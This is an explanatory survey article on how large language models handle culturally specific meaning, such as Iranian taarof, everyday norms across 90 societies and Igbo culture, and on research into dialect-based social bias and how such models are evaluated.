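# Cultural Meaning and Social Bias in Large Language Models, and the Case for Multidisciplinary Evaluation

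## Language models, culture, social bias and how models are tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to translate, draft condolence letters, explain a diagnosis or sort job applications. These tasks involve words, manners and social groups that mean different things in different places. Research on how well the models handle these differences has focused on two problems. One is culturally specific meaning, or what a word, act or situation means to members of a group, which an outsider may miss even when the literal content is clear. The other is social bias, a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people because of the group they belong to or appear to belong to.

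### Where a model's default answers come from

Developers train a language model's behavior rather than programming it line by line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they collect text from across the internet, filter it, and feed it to a network of simple connected units. When the network makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections. This "pre-training" takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of text.

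After a model has learned to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also have people, usually called annotators, judge its outputs, and then train it further to produce more of the kind of answer they prefer. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), post-training data are skewed toward the annotators' norms of professionalism, risk and appropriate behavior. So when a user gives no hint of who or where they are, the model's default answer reflects both the most common habits in its training text and the annotators' preferences.

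Uneven coverage matters because prediction favors whatever is common. Suppose that in the training text, 95 out of 100 guests accept a cup of tea with thanks, and the other five refuse it twice before accepting. Even though the text includes both customs, a model predicting a guest's next line will do best by predicting thanks, unless earlier text clearly points to the other custom.

Some groups also write far less of the web than others. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* that Reddit, X and Wikipedia mostly reflect users who are Western, male, urban and comfortable online. They are criticizing test material, but Wikipedia and general web crawls are also standard sources of training text (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*). Languages with a small digital presence are underrepresented in the same way.

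More text in more languages would probably help, but it may not fix the problem. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) separates coverage of a language from competence in the culture of its speakers. Pawar and colleagues borrow from the anthropologist Edward Hall the idea of high-context communication, in which much of the meaning comes from shared history, ritual and relationships rather than explicit words. People seldom write down what everyone present already knows, so a model could be trained on plenty of text in a language and still miss much of this meaning.

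### Three ideas of culture

Anthropologists have never settled on a definition of culture. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) counted eleven in a single chapter of a respected introduction to anthropology. People who test language models still have to decide what to treat as culture, and AlKhamissi and colleagues sorted these choices into types, three of which are rival ideas of what culture is.

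The simplest approach treats culture as a list of traits and facts, such as foods, holidays, greetings and seating customs at dinner. Facts are convenient because people can look them up.

Another approach treats culture as a set of shared values. Researchers survey many people on how strongly they agree with statements about family, religion or authority, then compare the averages, usually by country. The approach comes from cross-cultural psychology. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute its popularity to scale, since the same questionnaire works for many populations and models. Anthropologists object that a national average hides disagreement and ongoing change within a country.

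Geertz took culture to be meaning that people enact in situations. He illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which three boys contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, one is winking at a friend, and the third is making fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time. A "thin description" reports only that movement, while a "thick description" reports what the boy is doing with it, which depends on a code he shares with his audience. Geertz wrote that "culture is public because meaning is." The meaning of a wink lies in the shared practice, so neither a list of eyelid movements nor an opinion poll about winking will capture it.

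Geertz was also arguing against the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who had defined culture as whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably among its members. On that view, one could in principle write out a culture's rules, and a stranger who followed them would pass for a native. Geertz thought this confused knowing how to wink with winking. But a test of a language model can only examine whether the model's output would pass, so even tests that cite Geertz arguably measure something closer to Goodenough's idea of culture.

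### One polite refusal, tested three ways

The Iranian etiquette known as taarof is a good case because people following it often say no when they mean yes. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* describes a broad set of behaviors that mark differences in social status, from letting someone else go through a door first to turning down hospitality. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Persian world of ‘ta’arof’* (2015) gives the textbook sequence for an offer of tea, in which the guest refuses, the host insists, and the guest accepts on the third round.

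Someone who thinks of culture as a set of traits would test a model's cultural knowledge with a quiz. Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture*, a country guide, advises visitors to "protest politely" before accepting another helping. That advice is easy to turn into a multiple-choice question about what a guest in Iran should do when the host offers more food, with "decline at first" as the correct answer.

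A researcher who thinks of culture as values would ask the model to rate, from one to five, how strongly it agrees that a polite guest declines the first offer. The score would be the distance between the model's answers and those of a sample of Iranians. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, young Iranians complain bitterly about taarof but still practice it. A model that matched their opinions perfectly might therefore predict their behavior badly.

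To test enacted meaning, the model has to be in the scene. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a set of 450 role-play scenes and wrote each one as a tuple:

$$I = \{E, R_u, R_m, C, U, A_{exp}\}$$

$E$ is the setting, $R_u$ and $R_m$ are the roles of the user and the model, $C$ is the background, $U$ is what the user says, and $A_{exp}$ is the reply that Persian custom would lead people to expect. In one scene, the model plays an employee whose boss gets up for coffee and offers a cup. The expected reply is to decline at first. In another, the model plays a chief executive, and an employee has brought a special tea from their own culture for everyone at a meeting. Declining the tea could seem disrespectful. A model that has memorized "Iranians refuse the first offer" would respond correctly to the coffee offer but wrongly refuse the tea. Taarof would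 be out of place in roughly three scenes in ten, including this one.

The scenes are still simplified. Each contains only one opening line, so the exchange never reaches the third round, when the guest should give in. Each also has an expected reply fixed in advance. But according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, genuine and insincere offers are often hard to tell apart, and sometimes the host is content with either answer.

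In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) writes that anthropologists produce a thick description by living among people for one to three years, joining in daily life and taking meticulous notes. She concedes that this is impractical for AI. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried something between this kind of fieldwork and thin evaluation. They asked people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures and discuss them in workshops, and left "good" and "representation" undefined so that participants could supply the meaning. They would keep thin evaluation for checking the observable things in a picture.

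### Social bias and the harm it does

Social bias is systematic by definition. A model is biased if it misjudges applicants more often when they have Nigerian names, whereas misjudging one applicant is just an error. The definition includes the words "appear to belong" because a model usually has only clues to a person's group, such as a name, a dialect or the mention of a mosque.

Researchers distinguish between representational and allocational harm to groups. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues define both harms for language models in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022). By their definitions, representational harm means portraying or referring to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. Allocational harm means distributing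 resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs, inequitably.

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists stereotyping, under-representation and denigration among the forms of harmful portrayal that the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished. Rauh and colleagues point to a subtler form, which linguists call marking. For example, a writer who specifies "the gay man" but writes just "the man" for a straight one treats straight men as the default and gay men as the exception.

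Rauh and colleagues observe that how a model portrays a group often affects how opportunities are allocated to it. A model that describes speakers of some dialect as uneducated harms them by the description alone, and if an employer uses the same model to rank applicants, those speakers may also lose interviews. In 2023, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* described language systems as not typically used to allocate opportunities. Three years later, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* discusses them as parts of decision-making systems. Measuring one harm does not measure the other, however, because a model might write insulting stories about a group and still rank its members' applications fairly, or do the reverse.

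Rauh and colleagues add a category, capability fairness, that connects bias with culture. It requires a model to perform equally well for different groups unless there is a justifiable reason for the difference. A model that understands an American's "no, thanks" but misreads an Iranian's works less well for the Iranian, even though it has not insulted anyone or withheld a loan.

Biases also differ in how many answers are needed to detect them. A single slur is harmful by itself, which Rauh and colleagues call instance harm. Context still matters, since "They should all be killed" reads differently after a remark about computer experiments with a bug in them. Distributional harm appears only across many answers. Their example is the phrase "he was a doctor", which is unobjectionable in one story. If a model writes a hundred stories about doctors whose gender the user left open, and ninety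 of the doctors are men, the imbalance needs explaining. Evaluators must also decide whether the right number would have been half or the actual share of men among doctors in a particular country, which the data cannot determine. A user who asked for one story cannot notice the pattern.

### Benchmarks, rubrics and automated judges

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be multiple choice or open-ended generation, in which the model writes freely. Open-ended generation is closer to what people use the models for, but it is harder to score because testers have to grade prose.

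One way to grade an answer is with a rubric, a list of criteria that are sometimes weighted. A rubric for the coffee scene might give two points for declining the first offer and one for warmth, and subtract one for a lecture on Persian customs. To grade thousands of answers, many researchers use an automated judge, a language model that scores a model's outputs in place of a person. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each scene together with the tested model's reply and the expected reply $A_{exp}$. GPT-4 returned 1 if the reply met the expectation and 0 if it did not, and the tested model's accuracy was the share of scenes scored 1. The standard for what Iranians consider polite came from $A_{exp}$, which the researchers drew from academic and cultural references and had five native Persian speakers review, so GPT-4 did not have to supply it. Without such a key, an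 automated judge has to rely on what it learned about good manners from the same kind of training as the model it is grading.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly with frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. A high score does not by itself show that a model has the ability the benchmark is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept in its name. Critics dispute how much construct validity existing tests of culture and bias have.

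### Who can say what a good answer is

A domain expert, such as a physician, linguist or anthropologist, has trained or professional knowledge of the subject being tested. An affected community is the people a model describes, serves or makes decisions about, who know the situation being tested from living in it. Appendix A of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes domain experts as "multidisciplinary practitioners or scholars" who know an industry or a setting where people use an AI system. Its description of affected communities includes people who never use the system but live with decisions based on its output. This wording may change, because in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics, from the framework.

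One person can fill both roles, as did each of the Persian-speaking reviewers, who had backgrounds in linguistics, social science and language technology. The roles still require different kinds of knowledge. Qadri and colleagues give the example of skin tone, which many tests use to measure diversity in images, although people in many cultures may not categorize one another by it.

Multidisciplinary evaluation can mean as little as asking a native speaker to proofread an answer key. AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead the work, from defining the problem through collecting and annotating data to the final evaluation. In this fuller sense, people from several disciplines and members of the affected community decide together what to test and what counts as a good answer.

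An invented case shows what each discipline might contribute. A hospital uses a chatbot to check on patients after surgery. The chatbot offers an elderly Iranian man a call from a nurse, and he replies that he would not want to trouble anyone. A linguist could say which phrasings of a refusal usually invite a second offer, and how they look when a Persian speaker writes them in English. An anthropologist could observe patients to find out whether they practice taarof with a machine at all. Schmer-Galunder notes, as a warning, that anthropologists built many of their influential concepts in the service of colonial administrators, sorting peoples into categories they had no part in writing. A psychologist could check whether what patients report on a questionnaire matches what they do.

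The surgeon knows which symptoms make it dangerous to take the man's "no" at face value. A lawyer knows what counts as refusing care and whether the hospital may treat patients differently by national origin. A computer scientist can run the same exchange thousands of times, changing only the name or the language, to find patterns that wouldn't be visible in a single conversation. The patient knows whether he wanted the call. He may have meant exactly what he wrote, and a model that assumed every Iranian's "no" meant "yes" would replace a cultural mistake with a stereotype.

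## The view that models miss culturally specific meaning

People who hold this view think that current models understand little about how life differs between societies, and that the models' fluent, polite prose hides this. The best evidence for this view concerns ordinary behavior, such as arguing at a party, rather than intricate customs like taarof.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models against the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies conducted in 2023 and 2024. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviors were in 10 situations, 150 scenarios in all, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers gave a model one scenario and the name of one society and asked it to estimate the average rating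 people there would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

The researchers explored GPT-5 first. They then registered two predictions before running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both predictions held for all three models. The four models were fairly recent, although newer ones existed by the time the paper appeared, including GPT-6, which the researchers used to review their drafts.

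A model can misjudge how much societies differ, and it can misjudge which societies are the strict ones. Eriksson and colleagues measured the two errors separately for each scenario. To measure size, they used the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average:

$$\text{spread ratio} = \frac{SD(\text{model's estimates across societies})}{SD(\text{survey averages across societies})}$$

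A ratio of 1 means the model's estimates differ across societies as much as the survey averages do. To measure the pattern, they correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The correlation is 1 if the model puts the societies in the right order with the right relative gaps, around 0 if its estimates do not track the survey, and −1 if it reverses the order but keeps the relative gaps.

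An example with invented numbers shows how these differ. Suppose people in three societies rate eating on a bus, and two models predict each society's average rating.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Spread ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1 | −1 |

A traveler relying on Model 1 would correctly learn that C is the most relaxed about it, but the model makes the three places look much too alike. Model 2 shows exactly the right amount of difference between them, but relying on it would get the traveler into trouble in A.

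The real models did badly on both measures. Their average spread ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, so they estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their average correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. Small samples make survey averages noisy, which lowers correlations, but correcting for this noise raised the average correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

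The models' low correlation with the truth is a more serious problem than their narrow spread. Doubling all of a model's differences between societies would roughly fix its spread but leave the wrong societies at the top. A narrow spread can also be reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about individual societies makes the smallest errors by keeping every guess near the world average. If guesses correlate with the truth at $r$, squared error is lowest when they spread $r$ times as widely as the truth does. For these models that would be a quarter to a third of the real spread, so they arguably separated the societies too much given how little information they had.

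The same models were good at a similar-looking task, estimating which behaviors people within a single society would mind more. Their estimates across the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87, and much of that ranking is common to many societies. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models beat nearly all individual people at this kind of estimate. But according to Eriksson and colleagues, the favorable evidence on everyday norms comes from one society, the United States, and a developer who tested only there could reasonably think the problem was solved.

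Accuracy also depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behavior that respondents tended to call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on it. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, but they call this provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviors. This explanation would fit the problem of high-context communication, since people rarely write down the norms for everyday behavior such as talking.

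The survey is open to objection because its respondents were volunteers, 70% of them students in the average society, and not a representative sample of any population. The researchers partly address this with two checks. On three questions about values, the sample's averages correlated with those of nationally representative surveys at 0.73 to 0.85. When they asked GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings, its correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general question. Nationally representative data on everyday norms would still be a better benchmark.

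### Poorer countries and local languages

The models' errors were larger for less developed societies. Across the 85 societies with a score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, development and error correlated at −0.52 to −0.77, depending on the model. Eriksson and colleagues warn against concluding that the models have simply learned more about rich countries than poor ones. More developed societies also tended to have more typical norms and to draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, both of which make a society easier to predict. The sharper line may matter especially, because within any society the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than respondents' ratings did. Such ratings would fit societies with strong contrasts better even if a model had learned nothing about them. Once the researchers accounted for both properties, most of the link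 with development disappeared, and for some models all of it did. However, development and sharp contrasts are so closely related that the data cannot cleanly separate their effects.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a knowledge gap, at least for one country. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.6, on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models' accuracy was about 30 points lower on Nigeria, and it was also lower on Nigeria in every other language tested. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions but by only 9 on the Nigerian ones, where the models knew less to begin with. However, these questions test factual knowledge, and a model could learn all the answers without learning a country's manners.

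Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models do better when addressed in the local language, using 16 societies, 30 scenarios and the survey's own translations. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also varied more, closing between 22% and 69% of the gap to the survey's spread. However, in a further comparison of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the added variation matched the survey better in only two of the four models.

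Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow an unusually clean comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each point of difference the survey found between the two countries, the models' estimates differed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. No model could distinguish the two countries' norms in either language. A prompt in Arabic indicates that the user is probably in the Arab world, but these models apparently applied the same norms to the whole region.

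### The country a model assumes when nobody names one

Because most people don't state their nationality when they ask a chatbot for advice, Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ratings closest to its ratings for Australia, followed by the United States.

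These default ratings were closer to each model's portrayal of Americans than to Americans' actual survey answers. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their survey answers matched the default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The default ratings are therefore not clear evidence that the models have absorbed American norms.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) had models answer survey questions as "an average person" and found a closer match with real Americans. GPT-5's answers were closest to those of the United States and about twice as far from those of India, the next closest country. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, also came out closest to the United States. The comparison covered only six countries, so one it left out, such as Canada, might be a better match.

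Models show a different default when they have to pick a country themselves. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. An automated judge extracted the countries from each answer, with 98% accuracy on the 264 items the researchers checked.

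The models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. Such countries made up 43% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. Among other countries, Japan and the United States dominated. Five models named Japan most often, two named the United States, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named each 1,493 times. In English, the models named Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers. The rankings varied somewhat by topic. Japan dropped to third or fourth for politics and history, and South Korea rose to third for media and entertainment.

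Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training to find out when this concentration arises. They used normalized entropy, which is 1 when a model spreads its mentions evenly over countries and 0 when it always names the same one. Entropy fell in seven of the eight models, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral-7B. Many of the post-trained models named more countries in total but mentioned a few of them far more often than before. The developers of the OLMo models also publish intermediate versions, so the researchers could compare entropy between training steps. The big drop came at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and later steps reversed little of it.

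This evidence is only suggestive. The comparison of models before and after post-training was only in English, and models without post-training need a differently worded prompt. Most of the eight models in the main test were small or old. Choosing Japan is also not a mistake when someone has asked for any place. The study measures models' default choices, which matter mainly if the same tendency shapes answers to people who did have a place in mind.

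In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, questions whose correct answers differ by country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number. The only clue to the country was the language. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the US Constitution, September 17, 1787. In 11 languages other than English, the models gave the American answer about 50% of the time. If they had chosen evenly among the countries that speak each language, their answers would have coincided with the American one about 26% of the time.

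In 6.5% of responses, a model replaced the local answer outright with the American one. More often (17.5%), it gave the right local answer and added the American one unasked. This much milder fault helps explain why post-training made the American tilt worse here too. Post-trained models listed more alternatives, presumably to be helpful, and the extra answer was very often the American one. It is not clear why models leaned toward Japan in one study and the United States in the other. Perhaps they draw on travel writing when asked for a cultural example and on reference material when asked about phone numbers.

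### Polite strangers and fluent outsiders

A model can get a norm's average rating right and still misinterpret what someone means. TaarofBench, a set of role-play scenes by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, tests whether models can interpret meaning in use. In one scene, a taxi driver in Iran ends the ride with "Be my guest this time." A model that thanks the driver and gets out without paying has understood the words but missed what he meant, because the passenger should insist on paying.

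Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models replied suitably 34% to 42% of the time in scenes that called for taarof. They scored 76% to 93% in scenes where taarof would be out of place, but a model with no knowledge of the custom could do well there just by being direct. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people. In scenes that called for taarof, native Persian speakers met the expectation 81.8% of the time and people of Iranian heritage 60.0%. Non-Iranians met it 42.3% of the time, about as often as the models.

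The politeness of a reply did not show whether it was right. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Some replies that looked right relied on a stereotype. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as a polite colleague in Iran would at first, but its stated reason was that men and women should not share food there, although the taarof norm in that scene does not depend on gender.

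These scores are too old to show how current models would do, but the effect of language is a more durable finding. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. These gains are far larger than those from using local languages in the 90-society study. One reason may be that Persian indicates the country much more precisely than Arabic does. To gain 30 points from translation, the models must already have had some of the relevant knowledge.

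The results for Igbo, a language of roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria, look worse. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) built 296 questions from community sources, and native speakers checked each one. The questions cover topics such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The researchers put every question to eight models as multiple choice, in English and Igbo. For a sample of 59 questions, they also asked the models for a short explanation. A native-speaking linguist graded 1,415 of the explanations, scoring cultural accuracy separately from language quality.

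Scoring language and cultural accuracy separately matters because the two scores were so far apart. Four models of middling overall performance averaged between 1.74 and 2.00 out of 2 for language, but about 0.1 for cultural accuracy. Switching from English to Igbo mostly lowered the language scores. For six of the eight models, it made no significant difference to cultural accuracy, which was already close to zero in English, so translation cannot be the main problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, with cultural accuracy rising from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the whole exchange was in Igbo.

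Multiple-choice testing hid nearly all of this. On the same 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. Some of the wrong options may have been too easy to spot. For example, one Igbo proverb is about sharing first with the extended family and then within the household, and one of its wrong options describes equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism." Someone who knew no Igbo proverbs could probably rule that out by its tone.

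The explanation scores all come from one person, so nobody knows how far another Igbo speaker would agree with them. The grader was also supposed to score accuracy and richness separately, but gave every explanation the same mark for both. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate explanation cannot be rich, which is reasonable but does not explain why no accurate explanation scored lower for richness. Like the taarof study, this one tested mostly older models. It provides strong evidence that fluency and cultural knowledge are different things, but weaker evidence about how much cultural knowledge the best models have now.

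### Why the differences flatten out

Eriksson and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the narrow spread in their results. The models may lack information about particular societies, they may have information that the prompts fail to bring out, or they may be bad at turning the information they have into numbers. The results don't show which explanation is correct, and more than one may apply.

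Poor calibration, or trouble with using numbers, seems the least likely to fully explain the results. Within a society, the models spread their ratings too widely rather than bunching them together. Changing the scale to run from 0 to 100 left the differences between societies about as compressed as before. Stretching or shrinking a set of estimates also does not change its correlation with the survey, so a simple error of scale could not explain the wrong pattern.

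There is good evidence that models often fail to use information they have. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models a conversation with small clues to the user's country, such as a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. They then showed the models a picture with a question about, for instance, the temperature. After one or two clues, the models could identify the country almost perfectly if asked, but they often answered the question about the picture in the wrong units. Instructing the models to work out the user's background before answering closed this gap in the larger ones. Units are among the easiest cultural conventions, so the failure is more striking, but the same fix may not work for harder ones.

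In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied three fairly small open models using 9,261 scenarios they built from the Cultural Atlas profiles of 75 countries. When the country was named, the models chose the documented behavior over an alternative 76% to 87% of the time, but produced it only 58% to 75% of the time when writing their own answers. The researchers also measured how much naming a country changed a model's internal state just before it answered. Naming the United States changed it least, which suggests that the models' default was already close to an American context.

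Arif and colleagues then added a false claim to the prompt, for example that Indonesians open gifts as soon as they receive them. The share of suitable answers fell to between 16% and 43%. When the researchers blocked Llama-3.1-8B from using the false claim while it generated its answer, its score rose from 18% to 58%, the same as without the claim. The model still had the knowledge but had followed the prompt instead. A user who confidently states outdated ideas about Indonesia could accidentally cause the same problem.

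For Igbo culture and Nigerian facts, better prompting looks less promising because most models did poorly however the researchers asked, though Gemini's improvement in Igbo makes this less certain. It seems reasonable to expect that models lack knowledge about communities that have written little online, and that they fail to use knowledge they already have about communities that outsiders have described in guidebooks.

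Another possibility is that models have information about each country, but of the wrong kind. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) argues that a model imitating survey respondents relies on a single expectation attached to the country's name, so further details about the person add little. If that expectation is something like a national reputation, it would explain why the 90-society estimates were best for kissing and flirting, which countries have reputations for, and nearly useless for talking.

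Reputations also go out of date, and the models were poor at estimating how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate norms from twenty years earlier, then compared the changes they described with the changes between two real surveys. When the researchers excluded norms about listening to music on headphones, the changes described by three of the models had essentially no relation to those in the surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.35.

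*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a similar lag in advice on personal dilemmas. Three recent models generally gave more individualist advice than a country's survey answers suggested, most of all for Nigeria. Japan was the only one of ten countries where the models erred in the other direction, giving advice that fit an old stereotype of Japanese tradition better than it fit recent survey answers.

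## The view that models reproduce social bias behind fair answers

On this view, post-training has taught models to answer fairly when a question is plainly about race, gender or religion, but has left most of the underlying associations in place. GPT-4 is the usual example. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it ambiguous questions from the BBQ benchmark, to which the fair answer is that there is not enough information. It chose that answer 98% of the time. But when they asked it to assign an executive job and a secretarial job to a White and a Black candidate, it tended to give the White candidate the executive job.

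The evidence that bias still appears in indirect tests like this one is much stronger than the evidence about how post-training affected it, because few studies compare a model before and after post-training.

### Judging a speaker by dialect

The best-known study of this kind is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which is now partly out of date because the newest model it tested was GPT-4. It adapted a technique from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. If the content is the same, any difference in the answers should come from the way of speaking.

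Hofmann and colleagues did this with text, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Because dialect and topic are correlated in real life, the researchers also tested tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other, and got similar results.

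The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 on the traits Americans associate with ethnic groups. The strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", when a prompt named African Americans, but all negative, such as "lazy", when the dialect was the only clue. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in the Princeton studies.

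The same method can test decisions. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. The strength of a job's link with African American English explained about a fifth of the variation in job prestige. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

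These figures don't estimate what would happen if a court used a language model. The models had to pick one of two outcomes based on a tweet, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounted for only 12 of the 72 sets of results on sentencing. The rest came from older models such as GPT-2. Still, a defendant's grammar should make no difference, and the gap in sentencing appeared in every model family except one.

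Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored each model's top associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when prompts named African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when prompts gave just the dialect. They describe this training as making the gap between the two worse. The gap did widen, but because the associations with named African Americans improved, not because the dialect associations got measurably worse. They explain the result by saying that common feedback data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. That is plausible, but it means the training left this prejudice largely unchanged rather than deepening it. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models.

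### Newer tests of dialect

Two studies from 2026 repeated the trait experiment, but not the experiments on jobs, convictions and sentences. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model in the GPT-4 series. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They rated tweets in African American English lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression. The difference grew when a model rated both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants for an employer.

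The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite, and this result counts against the idea that models discriminate only when the prompt doesn't raise the subject. Perhaps post-training covers questions about African Americans better than questions about African American English. The later study also asked about the tweet rather than the person, and a low sophistication score is less damning for a tweet.

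Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the differences on some traits when models rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings. The result is a small-scale example of what this view predicts, which is that training fixes the behavior it targets but leaves closely related behavior mostly unchanged.

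Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, on 260 sentences in four varieties of English. The models scored adjectives for a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. For each adjective, the researchers calculated

$$q = \log P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \log P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{standard American English})$$

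after adjusting the probabilities for the length of the word. A $q$ of 0 means the dialect makes no difference. Negative adjectives for tenants who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin averaged 0.181, and since $e^{0.181}$ is about 1.20, the models were about 20% more likely to use such a word for them.

Compared with standard American English, the average for negative adjectives across all three settings was +0.154 for African American English and +0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin. It was −0.167 for formal Nigerian English, so the models described its speakers less negatively. The stereotypes also differed. Among the negative adjectives for a neighbor, "shady" rose most for African American English and "foreign" for Nigerian Pidgin.

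However, the effects are small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivia, such as whether the person likes red or blue, the scores moved only modestly less. Nigerian Pidgin raised the scores for "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which seems to reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the text more than a stereotype. African American English raised the negative word in such pairs more than its opposite. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

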